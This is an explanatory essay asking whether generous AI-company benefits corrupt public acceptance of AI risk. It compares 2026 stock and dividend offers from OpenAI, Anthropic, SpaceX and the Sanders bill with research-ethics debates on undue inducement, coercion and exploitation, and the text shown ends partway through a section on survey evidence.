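# Undue inducement and whether generous AI benefits corrupt public acceptance of risk

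## The worry about large payments and the AI offers it is applied to

On October 19, 2026, Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, promised one share in the company to every child in the United States. Cellini noted in *A Share of the Rent* (2026) that a share had closed at $146.03 the previous Friday. SpaceX is best known for rockets, but in February it absorbed xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, and according to its filings it set aside part of the money from its stock market listing for AI computing. A child who receives the share therefore owns a very small part of an AI developer.

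AI development also exposes those children and their parents to risks that the companies acknowledge. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned Congress that AI was making it too easy to create biological weapons, Fortune reported. Anthropic wrote in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that AI might bring instability for many workers. Musk's pledge therefore raises the question of whether a share of the gains leads people to put up with dangers they would otherwise oppose, and that question applies well beyond SpaceX.

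Research ethicists, who help set standards for experiments on people, have dealt with a similar question for decades. Researchers often pay volunteers, and some ethicists fear that a large enough payment can lead volunteers to judge badly and accept risks against their own interests or values. They call such an offer an undue inducement, though they disagree about the exact definition. The worry about AI is that shares, dividends and free services could affect a whole population as a large fee might affect one volunteer.

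### Payment in research with human volunteers

Many people who join medical studies take on risk mainly for the benefit of others. A healthy volunteer in an early drug trial, for example, has no illness for the drug to treat, but takes a compound that few people have ever taken so that researchers can learn what dose the body tolerates. Two things protect the volunteer from a bad study, which are review by an independent committee and the volunteer's own informed consent.

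Informed consent is a voluntary agreement to take part in a study by someone who understands what it involves. The standard American account is in the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Congress had created the commission in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades and withheld treatment. The commission divided consent into three elements. Researchers must give volunteers the relevant information, including the study's purpose, its risks and the right to withdraw. They must present it in a way volunteers can understand. And the agreement must be voluntary, which the commission took to mean free of coercion and undue influence.

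On this account, coercion requires a threat. A prison doctor coerces an inmate by telling him that refusal will count against his parole. Undue influence works through an offer, which the commission described as "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture". It also discussed pressure from people in authority, so undue influence is the broader term, and undue inducement is the part that involves rewards. The commission warned that an inducement acceptable for most people may be undue for someone who is especially vulnerable. It gave no dollar figure and no test for when a reward becomes excessive.

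The independent committee reviews a study before researchers recruit anyone. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board, and it follows the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects. A board has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns lie outside science and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits volunteers can expect and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. A study that fails this test cannot go ahead, even if people are willing to volunteer.

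The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees US drug trials, tells boards to treat payment as a recruitment incentive, not as a benefit to weigh against a study's risks. If boards did count it as a benefit, a sponsor could make almost any study look acceptable by raising the payment.

The Common Rule contains little about payment. Investigators may seek consent only under conditions that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence", and boards must look for extra safeguards where volunteers are likely to be vulnerable to either, as children, prisoners and economically disadvantaged people may be. The regulations define neither term. The Office for Human Research Protections, the federal office that enforces them, gives the example of an investigator who offers psychology students extra course credit for taking part in research. If this is the only way to earn extra credit,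 the investigator unduly influences the students. Also offering a comparable assignment outside the research largely avoids the problem. In this example, undue influence depends on whether students have another way to earn the same reward, and hardly at all on the size of the reward.

The 2016 guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), prepared with the World Health Organization, say that researchers should reasonably reimburse volunteers for their expenses and reasonably compensate them for their time and inconvenience. Compensation must not be so large that people consent "against their better judgment", which CIOMS calls undue inducement, and a local ethics committee must approve the amounts. The same limit applies to compensation in kind, such as free health care unrelated to the study.

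CIOMS adds two points that matter for AI. Researchers should not raise compensation as the risk rises, because the money is for time and inconvenience. And when a participant cannot consent, such as a young child, the guardian who gives permission should only be reimbursed for expenses, since otherwise the guardian could profit from exposing the child to danger.

### OpenAI's proposals for a public stake

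The earliest of the current offers came from OpenAI, which proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund would take a stake in the growth AI brings to companies in general and distribute the returns directly to people, whether or not they already own investments. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that the AI companies had still not settled how their plans would work, how open they would be, or who would choose the beneficiaries.

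A more definite plan surfaced on July 2, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company. Reuters relayed the terms in *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports* but could not immediately verify them. OpenAI's executives had suggested that each leading American AI company put 5 percent of its equity into a vehicle modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned corporation that Alaska seeded with oil revenue and that pays residents a yearly dividend. Chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly discussed the idea with President Trump and with the commerce and treasury secretaries. Cellini put OpenAI's part at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's valuation of $852 billion.

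In *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, Axios quoted a person familiar with the talks who called them "very preliminary". Axios reported that households might receive their exposure through Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, or through some other vehicle, and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government bought its stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, but no comparable law covers the AI companies. Neither Reuters nor Axios reported who would vote the shares.

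In July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. The week before, OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Axios pointed out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in the outcome of such decisions. This feature of the plan has a parallel in research ethics, where the Common Rule bars board members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest.

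The proposal does not seem to have advanced. As of October 28, Cellini had found no reports of progress since July, and OpenAI does not expect to list its shares until 2027. Political interest in the general idea extends beyond that company, though. Trump said in early June that the government might take equity stakes in AI companies and spoke of making the public "a partnership in this revolution", as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

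### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to have ten times as much. On June 18 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, collected in stock, on the largest AI companies. Quartz (2026) reported that the tax would apply to firms with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from AI, so that the public would receive half of only the AI business.

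The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the public fund holding the shares would be worth about $7 trillion at June's valuations. An annual dividend of 5 percent would pay out $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people. Sanders's office adds that if the companies lose value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. That would spare the federal budget, but the dividend would shrink with the share price, so households would receive less.

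If a 50 percent stake in the companies yields about $1,000 a person each year, a 5 percent stake in the same companies, as in OpenAI's plan, would yield about $100 at the same payout rate.

The bill differs most from the company offers in how it handles control. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office says the commission's job would be to block decisions that hurt the public and press for policies that help. Sanders said at the launch that Americans must be able to slow the technology down. A household that took his dividend would thus gain some indirect say over the risk along with the money, whereas a research volunteer's fee brings no such say. It is uncertain how much influence the household would have, because it would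 depend on the president, Congress and seven appointees, any of whom might come to care more about the dividend than about the danger.

The bill has not become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and unless both chambers pass the bill by then, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, announced its fund on October 18, a month before it listed on the stock market. It committed 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Cellini reports that Forbes valued the first 5 percent at about $100 billion, assuming a $2 trillion listing, and that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline.

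No individual has a claim on this money. Anthropic wrote that the fund might make large donations to established nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations", and its one worked example was help for people whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund also has no obvious source of cash yet. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that donations could come from selling shares or, later, from dividends. Anthropic has separately suggested a "digital dividend", a payment to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector. That would be closer to what Sanders proposes, but it would need legislation and is not part of the fund.

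Anthropic will own the fund outright and set it up as a limited liability company. It chose this form over a charity so that it could move between different kinds of giving, and it has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Pollard and Grantham-Philips, drawing on interviews with specialists in philanthropy, report that a private foundation must distribute at least 5 percent of its endowment each year, while a limited liability company has no such duty and need not disclose as much. It can also pay individuals in ways that a charity could not, which would make direct payments to the public possible.

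Who decides therefore depends on who runs Anthropic, and the listing changed that. Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale closed on November 20, with 1.127 billion shares sold to the public at $83 each. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, the seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote and no claim on profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they appoint new trustees themselves. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the general vote, which the founders can carry alone, chooses the other three. The fund's intended beneficiaries have no vote unless they buy shares, and all holders of ordinary voting shares together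 have 49.9 percent of the general vote.

If the stockholder approval takes the form of an ordinary general vote, the founders could therefore grant it by themselves. It is unclear whether they have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the approval was still outstanding on October 26 and that recipients and governance were undecided. Two days later, Cellini found no sign of a date for the vote. Anthropic had said that governance details would follow in the coming months. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act. At that time, nobody had received anything from the fund.

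### SpaceX shares through Trump Accounts

Musk's pledge came the day after Anthropic's announcement and has progressed fastest. He first pledged to give each child in the country one of his own shares in 2027. Cellini put the total for about 72 million children at roughly $10.5 billion. Trump said the same day that the shares would go through Trump Accounts.

Under temporary Treasury regulations that Cellini summarizes, a family cannot refuse a gift of stock to a child's account. It generally cannot sell the stock until five years have passed or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. A newborn's share would stay locked until the child was about five, and a 15-year-old's for about two years. Parents could not spend the gift on rent or a medical bill, however much they needed to. This makes it a weak inducement by the standards of research ethics, where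 the usual example is a person who takes a risk because they need cash now. It also puts the adults in an odd position, because they are the ones who vote and object, but the asset belongs to their children.

On November 25 the offer changed. SpaceX would contribute one share of its Class A stock to every active Trump Account, and Musk would match it, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*. CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* (2026) described this as a doubling of the commitment. At October's price, two shares would be worth about $292. A child without an account would receive nothing until somebody opened one. Musk has also spoken of giving all American children a share every year. Over a whole childhood the sums would no longer be trivial, but they would depend entirely on his continued willingness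 and on the price of SpaceX stock.

According to Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, SpaceX will issue new shares for its half of the gift, which dilutes the holdings of its other investors, and Musk's half will wait until June 2027, when the restriction on selling his own stock ends. So for the moment other shareholders bear much of the cost. The gift hardly changes Musk's control of SpaceX. He has more than 82 percent of the votes, and Cellini quotes a Bloomberg Opinion calculation that the original gift would lower this by about a tenth of a percentage point.

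On Sunday, December 6, Musk said that SpaceX could begin distributing shares within a week. The News International's *Elon Musk promises free SpaceX shares for children through Trump Accounts* (2026) noted that he spoke two days before the end of the 180-day period after the listing when early holders could not sell. He also urged parents to sign their children up, according to CBS News' *SpaceX shares could reach kids' Trump Accounts in about a week* (2026). If he keeps to this timetable, the SpaceX shares will be the first of these offers to give an asset to millions of people.

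### Free services and national investment

Some benefits come without shares or dividends. Anthropic has opened Claude to 10,000 scientists at no cost to start, according to its website. A verified head of a research group qualifies for a team subscription and can then add colleagues to standard seats for free, or to premium seats at $15 a month, for up to a year. The company decides who qualifies and for how long. Since the offer is useful mainly to people who already want the product, it resembles an ordinary free trial, and few ethicists would worry about it if it came from a maker of laboratory software. It matters here because the public turns to scientists, among others, for a view on whether AI is dangerous. CIOMS, as noted, counts services as well as money when judging whether compensation is too large.

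National investment is a looser kind of offer. At the White House in January 2025, with Trump present, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs and economic benefit for the whole world. A resident near one of the new data centers holds no stake in Stargate and cannot individually accept or decline it. Any benefit reaches people through wages, local taxes and growth, and the companies choose the sites and the pace. Governments present roads and factories to voters in much the same way. Stargate differs because companies also use the data centers to train the more capable systems that worry people.

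### What recipients give up

None of these offers requires recipients to give up their objections. A parent whose child receives SpaceX shares can still campaign for a halt to AI development, and a scientist with free access to Claude can still sign an open letter against Anthropic. The industry's opponents would receive Sanders's dividend on the same terms as everyone else. Users of a free AI service do accept terms of use, but those concern how they use the product.

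In research, payment is explicitly tied to risk. A volunteer who enrolls in a study receives the fee and takes on the risk, while one who declines does neither. Even then, the Common Rule bars researchers from using a consent form to make volunteers waive their legal rights. The AI offers don't tie payment to risk. A family that receives the shares faces the same danger from a biological weapon or a lost job as a family that doesn't, and refusing the shares would not reduce that danger.

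Undue inducement may still be a concern here, even though there is no consent for the payment to corrupt. A company that wants to build a risky technology in a democracy needs enough people not to oppose it in elections, in hearings and in the places where it wants to build. Such acquiescence falls short of consent, since people can give it without signing anything or ever judging the risk acceptable. Critics and defenders of the offers disagree about whether shares and dividends produce this acquiescence, and whether that would amount to buying it.

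## What makes an offer undue

Abadie, Anderson and colleagues complained in *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* (2025) that ethics committees still get little guidance on what counts as undue influence.

Many committee members define undue influence very broadly. *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Research* (Wertheimer 2012) reports a survey of research ethics professionals in which about 98 percent agreed that payment is an undue influence when it distorts people's ability to perceive risks and benefits accurately. But 81 percent also considered payment an undue influence whenever it gets people to take part who otherwise would not. By that standard, every incentive that works is undue, including $20 that persuades a teenager to mow a lawn. Yet 58 percent thought it acceptable to offer healthy volunteers money as an incentive. If everyone answered both questions,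 at least 39 percent accepted such incentives while counting any effective incentive as undue.

A usable definition therefore has to add something to the fact that money changed a person's mind. Bioethicists disagree about what to add.

### Serious risk and bad judgment

Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* summarizes a definition that Ezekiel Emanuel, an American physician and bioethicist, published with colleagues. An offer is undue only when it presents a highly attractive good, it undermines the person's judgment, and the person then agrees to serious risks that threaten his or her fundamental interests. By this definition, an offer is not undue if a volunteer thinks carefully and accepts a large fee for a risky study, or if she signs up foolishly for a harmless one.

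Emanuel has not always mentioned judgment when describing undue inducement. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019) quotes a 2005 sentence of his that describes it as offering people goods "to assume clearly excessive and unreasonable risks". *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* (Chi, Owino and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar definition with four criteria: the offer is desirable, it is excessive or irresistible, it leads people to take part when they otherwise would not, and the study may involve serious burdens or harm. This definition does not require bad judgment either, since people make many sensible decisions that they would not make without pay.

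Every version includes serious risk or harm, and Bioethics Today concludes that this alone makes an offer unethical. On this reading, the problem is the dangerous study, and the money only leads people into it. Emanuel went further in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004), arguing that a trial that meets the usual ethical requirements cannot unduly induce anyone, because those requirements rule out a substantial risk of serious harm.

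### The volunteer's own values

Largent and Fernandez Lynch (2017), in *Paying Research Participants*, accept most of this but doubt that a committee can protect every volunteer. They define undue influence as an offer of excessive reward that leads to bad judgment, meaning a choice "unreasonably against the offeree's self-defined values and interests". A committee approves a study for a general population, without knowing what each volunteer cares about.

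They illustrate the definition with a neighbor, Cate, who would rather stay indoors after a blizzard. If you pay her to shovel your sidewalk, you get her to do something reasonable that she would otherwise not do, which is mere influence. If she has a heart condition that makes shoveling deadly, a large payment could be undue. The size of the payment alone does not make the offer undue. If it is reasonable for Cate to shovel for nothing, it is still reasonable for $1,000.

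In a study that a committee has properly approved, then, most volunteers cannot be unduly influenced. Largent and Fernandez Lynch make an exception for people who lie to get in and for people who know they have an unusual vulnerability that the committee could not be expected to consider. For example, numbness in the fingers is a nuisance to most people but could end a concert pianist's career. The risk can also be to a person's integrity, as when a Jehovah's Witness joins a study that requires a blood transfusion solely for the fee. A man with an undiscovered allergy to a new preservative may be harmed, but he is not unduly influenced, because the money could not have clouded his judgment of a risk he didn't know about.

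This definition is hard for an observer to apply. The fee may have clouded the pianist's judgment, or he may be behind on his mortgage and have decided soberly that the money matters more. Largent and Fernandez Lynch accept that such a sober decision is reasonable, as it can be for a soldier or a firefighter, and that observers often cannot tell which decision he made.

Largent and Fernandez Lynch also extend the definition to cover harm to other people. In one example, a man called Brian joins a weight-loss study and hides that he is in another one, which the rules forbid because it would spoil the data. The lie earns him money and, by stipulation, adds no risk to him. Emanuel's definition does not cover him, but Largent and Fernandez Lynch count him as unduly influenced because volunteers usually can't tell whether a rule protects them or the data. That argument shows that Brian is gambling,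 but not that he acted against his own values, and they accept that a reader may want to treat lies like his as a separate problem.

In a law review article, Largent and Fernandez Lynch (2017) blame much of the worry about paying research participants on "research exceptionalism", the idea that taking risks in research differs in some important way from taking them elsewhere. They consider nine justifications for this idea and reject them all where payment is concerned. If they are right, a definition that makes a trial's payment undue should also make an equivalent wage for similar risks undue.

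### Distorted judgment and concealment

*Compensation for cures* quotes a 2001 warning from Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, that large sums can "distort judgment and push people toward deception". She opposed researchers using large payments simply to entice people, outbid other studies or make up for risk.

Wertheimer describes two ways an offer might distort judgment. In tunnel vision, a person looks at the gain and ignores the cost. In myopia, a person gives too much weight to gains that come soon and too little to costs that come later. Both are faults in reasoning, so an offer could distort a volunteer's judgment even if the study suited her. Emanuel's definition would not cover her case, because she has taken no serious risk against her interests. Experimenters can also look for distortion, and they have so far found little of it.

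Concealment is a separate problem from misunderstanding the risk, because a volunteer who lies about her medical history may understand the danger perfectly. Her lie may endanger her, the study's data, or both.

*Compensation for cures* allows that money could make some people discount risks in a way they would disown if they were thinking clearly, but doubts that committee members know enough about a particular volunteer to choose for her. That is a fair objection to capping pay to protect people's judgment, but a weaker one when the fear is that volunteers will conceal information. Researchers can check medical facts, and Largent and Fernandez Lynch suggest using objective tests and registries of volunteers instead of relying on people's word.

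### Acting against one's better judgment

Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, treat an incentive as a form of power, one of the ways of getting people to do what you want, along with persuasion and coercion. Economists usually treat it as a trade that leaves both sides better off. In Grant and Sugarman's view, an incentive, like the other forms of power, can be used wrongly even when the other person agrees.

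They distinguish incentives from compensation. Compensation, such as a travel refund or a wage, makes up for something the volunteer has spent or done, so it can be fair or unfair. An incentive is something extra meant to change a decision, and the right amount is whatever does that most efficiently. In 1999, Grady and Neal Dickert recommended paying volunteers the hourly wage of unskilled laborers, which is compensation in this sense.

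For Grant and Sugarman, an incentive is an undue influence when it corrupts people's judgment, tempting them to act against their principles or their better judgment. This depends on the kind of reluctance the money has to overcome, not on the amount itself. Paying $1,000 for a completed questionnaire would be foolish but would wrong nobody. They also compare two policies for an overpopulated country. Many people would accept free sterilization but worry about a large cash reward for it, because the reward would sway people who do not want to be sterilized.

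Grant and Sugarman call incentives highly questionable under any of five conditions, and more so when several occur together:

- The volunteer depends on the researcher.
- The risks are particularly high.
- The research is degrading.
- The volunteer's aversion to the study is so strong that only a relatively large incentive will secure consent.
- The volunteer's aversion is one of principle.

Grant and Sugarman have little objection to money itself, even when participants depend on the person recruiting them. If a professor offers psychology students extra credit for taking part in research, Grant and Sugarman would rather the professor paid cash, because cash does not draw on the authority to grade. They would prefer that professors not recruit their own students at all.

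They apply the same reasoning to completion bonuses, which volunteers receive only if they stay to the end. A bonus for filling in several questionnaires is harmless, but one for undergoing repeated biopsies can push people to ignore a reasonable wish to leave. It also removes a safeguard, because volunteers who leave show researchers when a study has become too burdensome.

Grant and Sugarman reject the view, held by some philosophers, that people cannot act against their own better judgment because whatever they choose reveals what they judged best. They answer that on this view, handing over a wallet at gunpoint is also a free choice. A theory that cannot distinguish that choice from an ordinary purchase leaves out a difference that people plainly experience.

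Grant and Sugarman acknowledge that researchers cannot know what each volunteer is thinking, and that researchers most need incentives where they have most reason to hesitate about using them. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that if a study cannot recruit without large incentives, people probably have strong aversions to it. This rule will produce false alarms. For example, a month's confinement in a clinic may require a large payment simply because a month is a long time.

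A later article, *Improving Ethical Review of Research Involving Incentives for Health Promotion*, explains how this differs from Grady's fear. The person doesn't overlook any facts, but she wants the reward so much that she knowingly acts against deeply held values. Her decision reflects the wishes of whoever made the offer more than her own. *Ethics of Buying DNA* makes the same distinction between distorting people's assessment of risk and paying them to do what they are strongly averse to, but holds that neither is a concern unless the risks are more than trivial.

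### Offers that people cannot resist

Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, drop that last requirement. They think an offer can be undue even in a safe study if it is so large that a person who does not want to take part cannot turn it down. Their example is someone who distrusts the researchers but enrolls because the money is too hard to refuse.

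Plenty of people work mainly for money without losing their autonomy, so Al and colleagues need a way to tell ordinary reluctance from the kind that shows a loss of autonomy. They borrow a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a decision is not a person's own if she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to make it. Researchers cannot observe this alienation directly, but they could compare regret and dropout rates with those in similar trials that offer smaller incentives. Al and colleagues admit that these measures are rough, since people also leave studies because of side effects or a new job.

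One proposal is to provisionally limit incentives to 100 euros, on top of whatever volunteers receive for their time and expenses. Its proponents concede that researchers have little evidence on whether incentives reduce voluntariness, so the limit is a precaution. The level also depends on who receives the offer, because what counts as a large sum varies between groups.

### Coercion

Committee members often treat undue inducement and coercion as the same thing. In the survey Wertheimer reported, 65 percent said payment coerces people if they take part when they otherwise would not, and 82 percent said it coerces them if they feel they have no reasonable alternative.

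Wertheimer and Miller (2008), in *Payment for research participation*, concluded that payment never coerces, though it may sometimes be an undue inducement. In their account, a person coerces someone into agreeing only by proposing to violate their rights, or to fail in an obligation, if they refuse, and only when they have no reasonable alternative. An armed robber meets both conditions. A surgeon who tells a man with appendicitis that he will probably die without an operation also leaves him no reasonable alternative, but does not threaten his rights, and the man's consent is valid. Researchers who offer money don't threaten anyone's rights either, because a volunteer who declines is no worse off than before.

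Wertheimer thinks that misusing the word "coercion" can do damage. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania planned to test a gene therapy on newborns with a usually fatal metabolic disorder, but others persuaded them to test it on adults, who could consent for themselves. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan held that parents of dying infants cannot give informed consent because the child's disease coerces them, a claim Wertheimer rejects. One of the adults in the trial was Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of the disorder, who died in September 1999, four days after his injection.

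Millum and Garnett accept Wertheimer and Miller's account of the coercion that invalidates consent, but argue that committee members are often worried about something else. They call it coercion as subjection, in which a person has to serve someone else's purposes in place of her own. This happens when three conditions hold. She acts because she has no other way to avoid something she considers unacceptably bad. The other party got her to act by helping to leave her no other way. The other party's reasons are not simply ones that also motivate her.

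Millum and Garnett's main example is a blood pressure trial in a poor part of sub-Saharan Africa. The study is not excessively risky, and volunteers who finish it receive about $100. Most people in the area live on less than a dollar a day, so the payment exceeds three months' income. A man who joins because he has no other way to feed his children meets all three conditions if the researchers want data and he wants money. Millum and Garnett doubt that a flu study paying $5,000 would coerce American college students, since the students have acceptable alternatives.

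Subjection in this sense harms the man, but it does not invalidate his consent, and the benefits may outweigh the harm. His subjection depends on how bad his alternatives are, not on the size of the offer, so cutting the fee would leave him poorer and just as subject to the researchers' will. Millum and Garnett suggest recruiting people who have better options or who share the study's aims, or paying more. They acknowledge that recruiting people with better options takes the money away from those who need it most.

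Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch, in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, see nothing wrong with people joining a study because they lack better options, or without caring about its goals. They too favor higher pay, so the dispute changes little in practice, but it matters more for theory. An offer adds an option, so Millum and Garnett have to explain how one more way out of poverty can make someone worse off in any respect. They answer that having to serve another's purposes to escape is bad for a person, even if he is much better off overall.

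### Exploitation

To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them. If Cate's work is worth $50 and you offer her $10, take it or leave it, she may accept because $10 is better than nothing. You have exploited her even though she understands the deal and gains from it. This exploitation comes from paying too little, whereas an undue inducement usually involves paying a great deal. A committee that lowers a fee to protect volunteers' judgment may therefore exploit them, which is the main reason Largent and Fernandez Lynch want committees to ask whether payments are high enough.

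The malaria study that Chi and colleagues followed in Kenya had to avoid paying either too much or too little. Researchers deliberately infected healthy adults and kept them in a residence for up to 25 days. They paid about $20 a day, up to about $500 in all, based partly on minimum wage guidance. Local interest was unusually high, and some people were visibly disappointed that they could not take part, which might worry a committee concerned about undue inducement. But the volunteers were giving up weeks of work and accepting an infection, and a much lower rate would have taken advantage of how few other sources of cash they had.

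Al and colleagues think that capping incentives exploits no one. They reason that volunteers have a claim to compensation for their time and burdens but not to an incentive, so it isn't unfair to withhold one. This argument works only if researchers have already paid fairly for everything the volunteers put up with. If a fair rate should also cover risk, as Largent and Fernandez Lynch suggest it may, volunteers may be owed some of what Al and colleagues call an incentive.

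### Bribery

A bribe rewards someone for breaking a duty, usually one owed to other people. Grant and Sugarman give the example of a customs official who takes money to overlook smuggling. They also regard some payment schemes for doctors as a form of bribery, because these schemes reward doctors for neglecting their main duty to patients. Paying volunteers in sound medical research is not bribery, because the volunteers do something worthwhile and break no duty.

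Undue inducement differs from bribery in that it mainly wrongs the person who receives the offer. A customs official can take a bribe with perfect judgment and at no risk to himself, and profit from it while the harm falls on the public.

Two of Grant and Sugarman's examples are close to the line between bribery and undue inducement. They call it a form of bribery to offer religious people large sums to work on the sabbath, because it is an attempt to make them act against what they see as their duty. But believers do not owe that duty to the public, and the offer wrongs the believers themselves, so undue inducement describes the case at least as well. The other example is the Willowbrook State School in New York, where researchers infected intellectually disabled children with hepatitis. Parents who enrolled a child in the research gained a place in residential care that was otherwise hard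 to get. These parents owed their children a duty, but they had not abandoned it. Grant and Sugarman object that the offer used the parents' concern for their children to overcome a reluctance that came from the same concern.

### Four hard cases

A commercial diver repairs pipelines on the seabed for several times what she could earn on land. She knows the work could kill her. Her pay is attractive and the risk is serious, but she has thought it through, so the offer is not undue by Emanuel's definition. For Largent and Fernandez Lynch, she has made a reasonable trade between competing interests. Grady's rule against paying people to make up for risk would rule out hazard pay if it applied outside research. The fears behind the rule would rule it out only if the money made the diver overlook the danger or led her to hide a medical condition.

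Grant and Sugarman's view of the diver is less clear. High risk is one of their five conditions, yet they see no ethical problem in offering incentives for dangerous occupations such as firefighting. Their distinction between wages and incentives suggests that the diver's regular pay is compensation for her work, while a special bonus to get her into a dive she dreads would be more suspect. Al and colleagues would probably not object to her pay either. They hold research to a higher standard than ordinary work, because researchers intervene on people's bodies and most jobs, unlike most studies, call for some skill.

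The man in the blood pressure trial is a different test of the definitions because his study is safe and the payment is very large for him. Emanuel's definition does not cover him, because he takes no serious risk. Largent and Fernandez Lynch's definition does not cover him either, because the study would be reasonable for him without any payment. Grady's fear hardly applies, because there is little danger for him to misjudge, unless he lies to get in. Grant and Sugarman would ask whether he is averse to the study, and would suspect that he is if only the poorest people will join.

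Al and colleagues are the most likely to object to paying a poor man to join a trial. They would consider the offer undue if he did not want to join but could not afford to refuse, however safe the trial was. They would reduce the incentive, while Millum and Garnett would consider paying him more. A smaller sum might be easier to refuse, but he would still be poor, and if he joined anyway he would have less money. The case for lowering his fee depends on his really wanting to stay out.

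The definitions of undue inducement come closest to agreement on the volunteer who hides an illness. Largent and Fernandez Lynch describe a woman called Ashley, who hides her history of cancer to join a trial because the fee is high. The trial excludes people who have had cancer because the drug could greatly increase their risk of getting it again. Emanuel's definition covers her even though a committee approved the trial, because the committee never judged the risk acceptable for someone with her history. Both of Grady's fears may apply. Concealment is not on Grant and Sugarman's list, but Ashley faces a particularly high risk and may well be acting against her better judgment. Al and colleagues recognize cases like hers as a form of undue inducement and recommend better screening, because they doubt that lower pay would prevent the lie.

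The definitions disagree most about a woman who believes contraception is wrong but joins a trial of a new birth control pill solely for a large fee. The risks are ordinary, she understands them, and she is truthful with the researchers. Emanuel's definition excludes her unless a breach of conscience counts as a serious harm, and neither of Grady's two fears applies. For Largent and Fernandez Lynch, the choice may go unreasonably against her own values, though she may also have weighed the matter and decided she needs the money more. Grant and Sugarman would object to the offer itself, because her aversion is one of principle. Al and colleagues would object if she could not resist the offer and later felt that the decision was not hers. People who oppose AI development on principle and are offered shares by an AI company are more like her than like the other three.

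| Definition | Well-paid diver | Poor volunteer in a safe, lucrative trial | Volunteer who hides an illness | Person paid to drop a principled objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel: attractive offer, bad judgment and serious risk | No | No | Yes | No, unless a breach of conscience counts as serious harm |
| Largent and Fernandez Lynch: choice unreasonably against the person's own values and interests | No | No | Yes | Possibly, but hard to tell from a considered trade |
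| Grady: distorted judgment or concealment | Only if the pay hides the danger from her | Only if he misjudges the study or lies to get in | Yes | No |
| Grant and Sugarman: corrupted judgment, with five aggravating conditions | Not the wage, perhaps a special bonus | Only if he is strongly averse to the study | Probably, because of the high risk | Yes |
| Al and colleagues: an offer the person cannot resist | No | Yes, if he wanted to refuse and could not | Yes, but screening is the remedy | Yes, if she could not resist the offer |

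## Whether large payments distort judgments of risk

Payment gets more people to join medical studies. In one example that Al and colleagues cite, researchers offered £100 in the invitation letters for five clinical trials, and the number of patients who consented rose by 5 percent. Neither side of the undue inducement debate disputes such results, but higher enrollment does not show that anyone judged badly.

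One way researchers have looked for bad judgment is to check whether payment makes people respond less to risk. Without pay, people who think a study is dangerous are usually less likely to join than people who think it is safe. If a payment closes that gap, danger counts for less in their decisions. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because ordinary hazard pay, such as a commercial diver's, also closes the gap.

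Researchers can also check whether payment changes what people believe about a risk or how carefully they read about it. The most convincing evidence would be people accepting offers they would turn down if they understood the odds.

### Surveys about imaginary studies

The early experiments used questionnaires. In a survey published in 2004, Scott Halpern and colleagues asked 126 patients with high blood pressure how willing they would be to join hypothetical drug trials that varied in payment, rate of side effects and chance of receiving a placebo. Patients were more willing when the pay was higher and less willing when the risk was higher, and the researchers found no sign that payment weakened the effect of risk.

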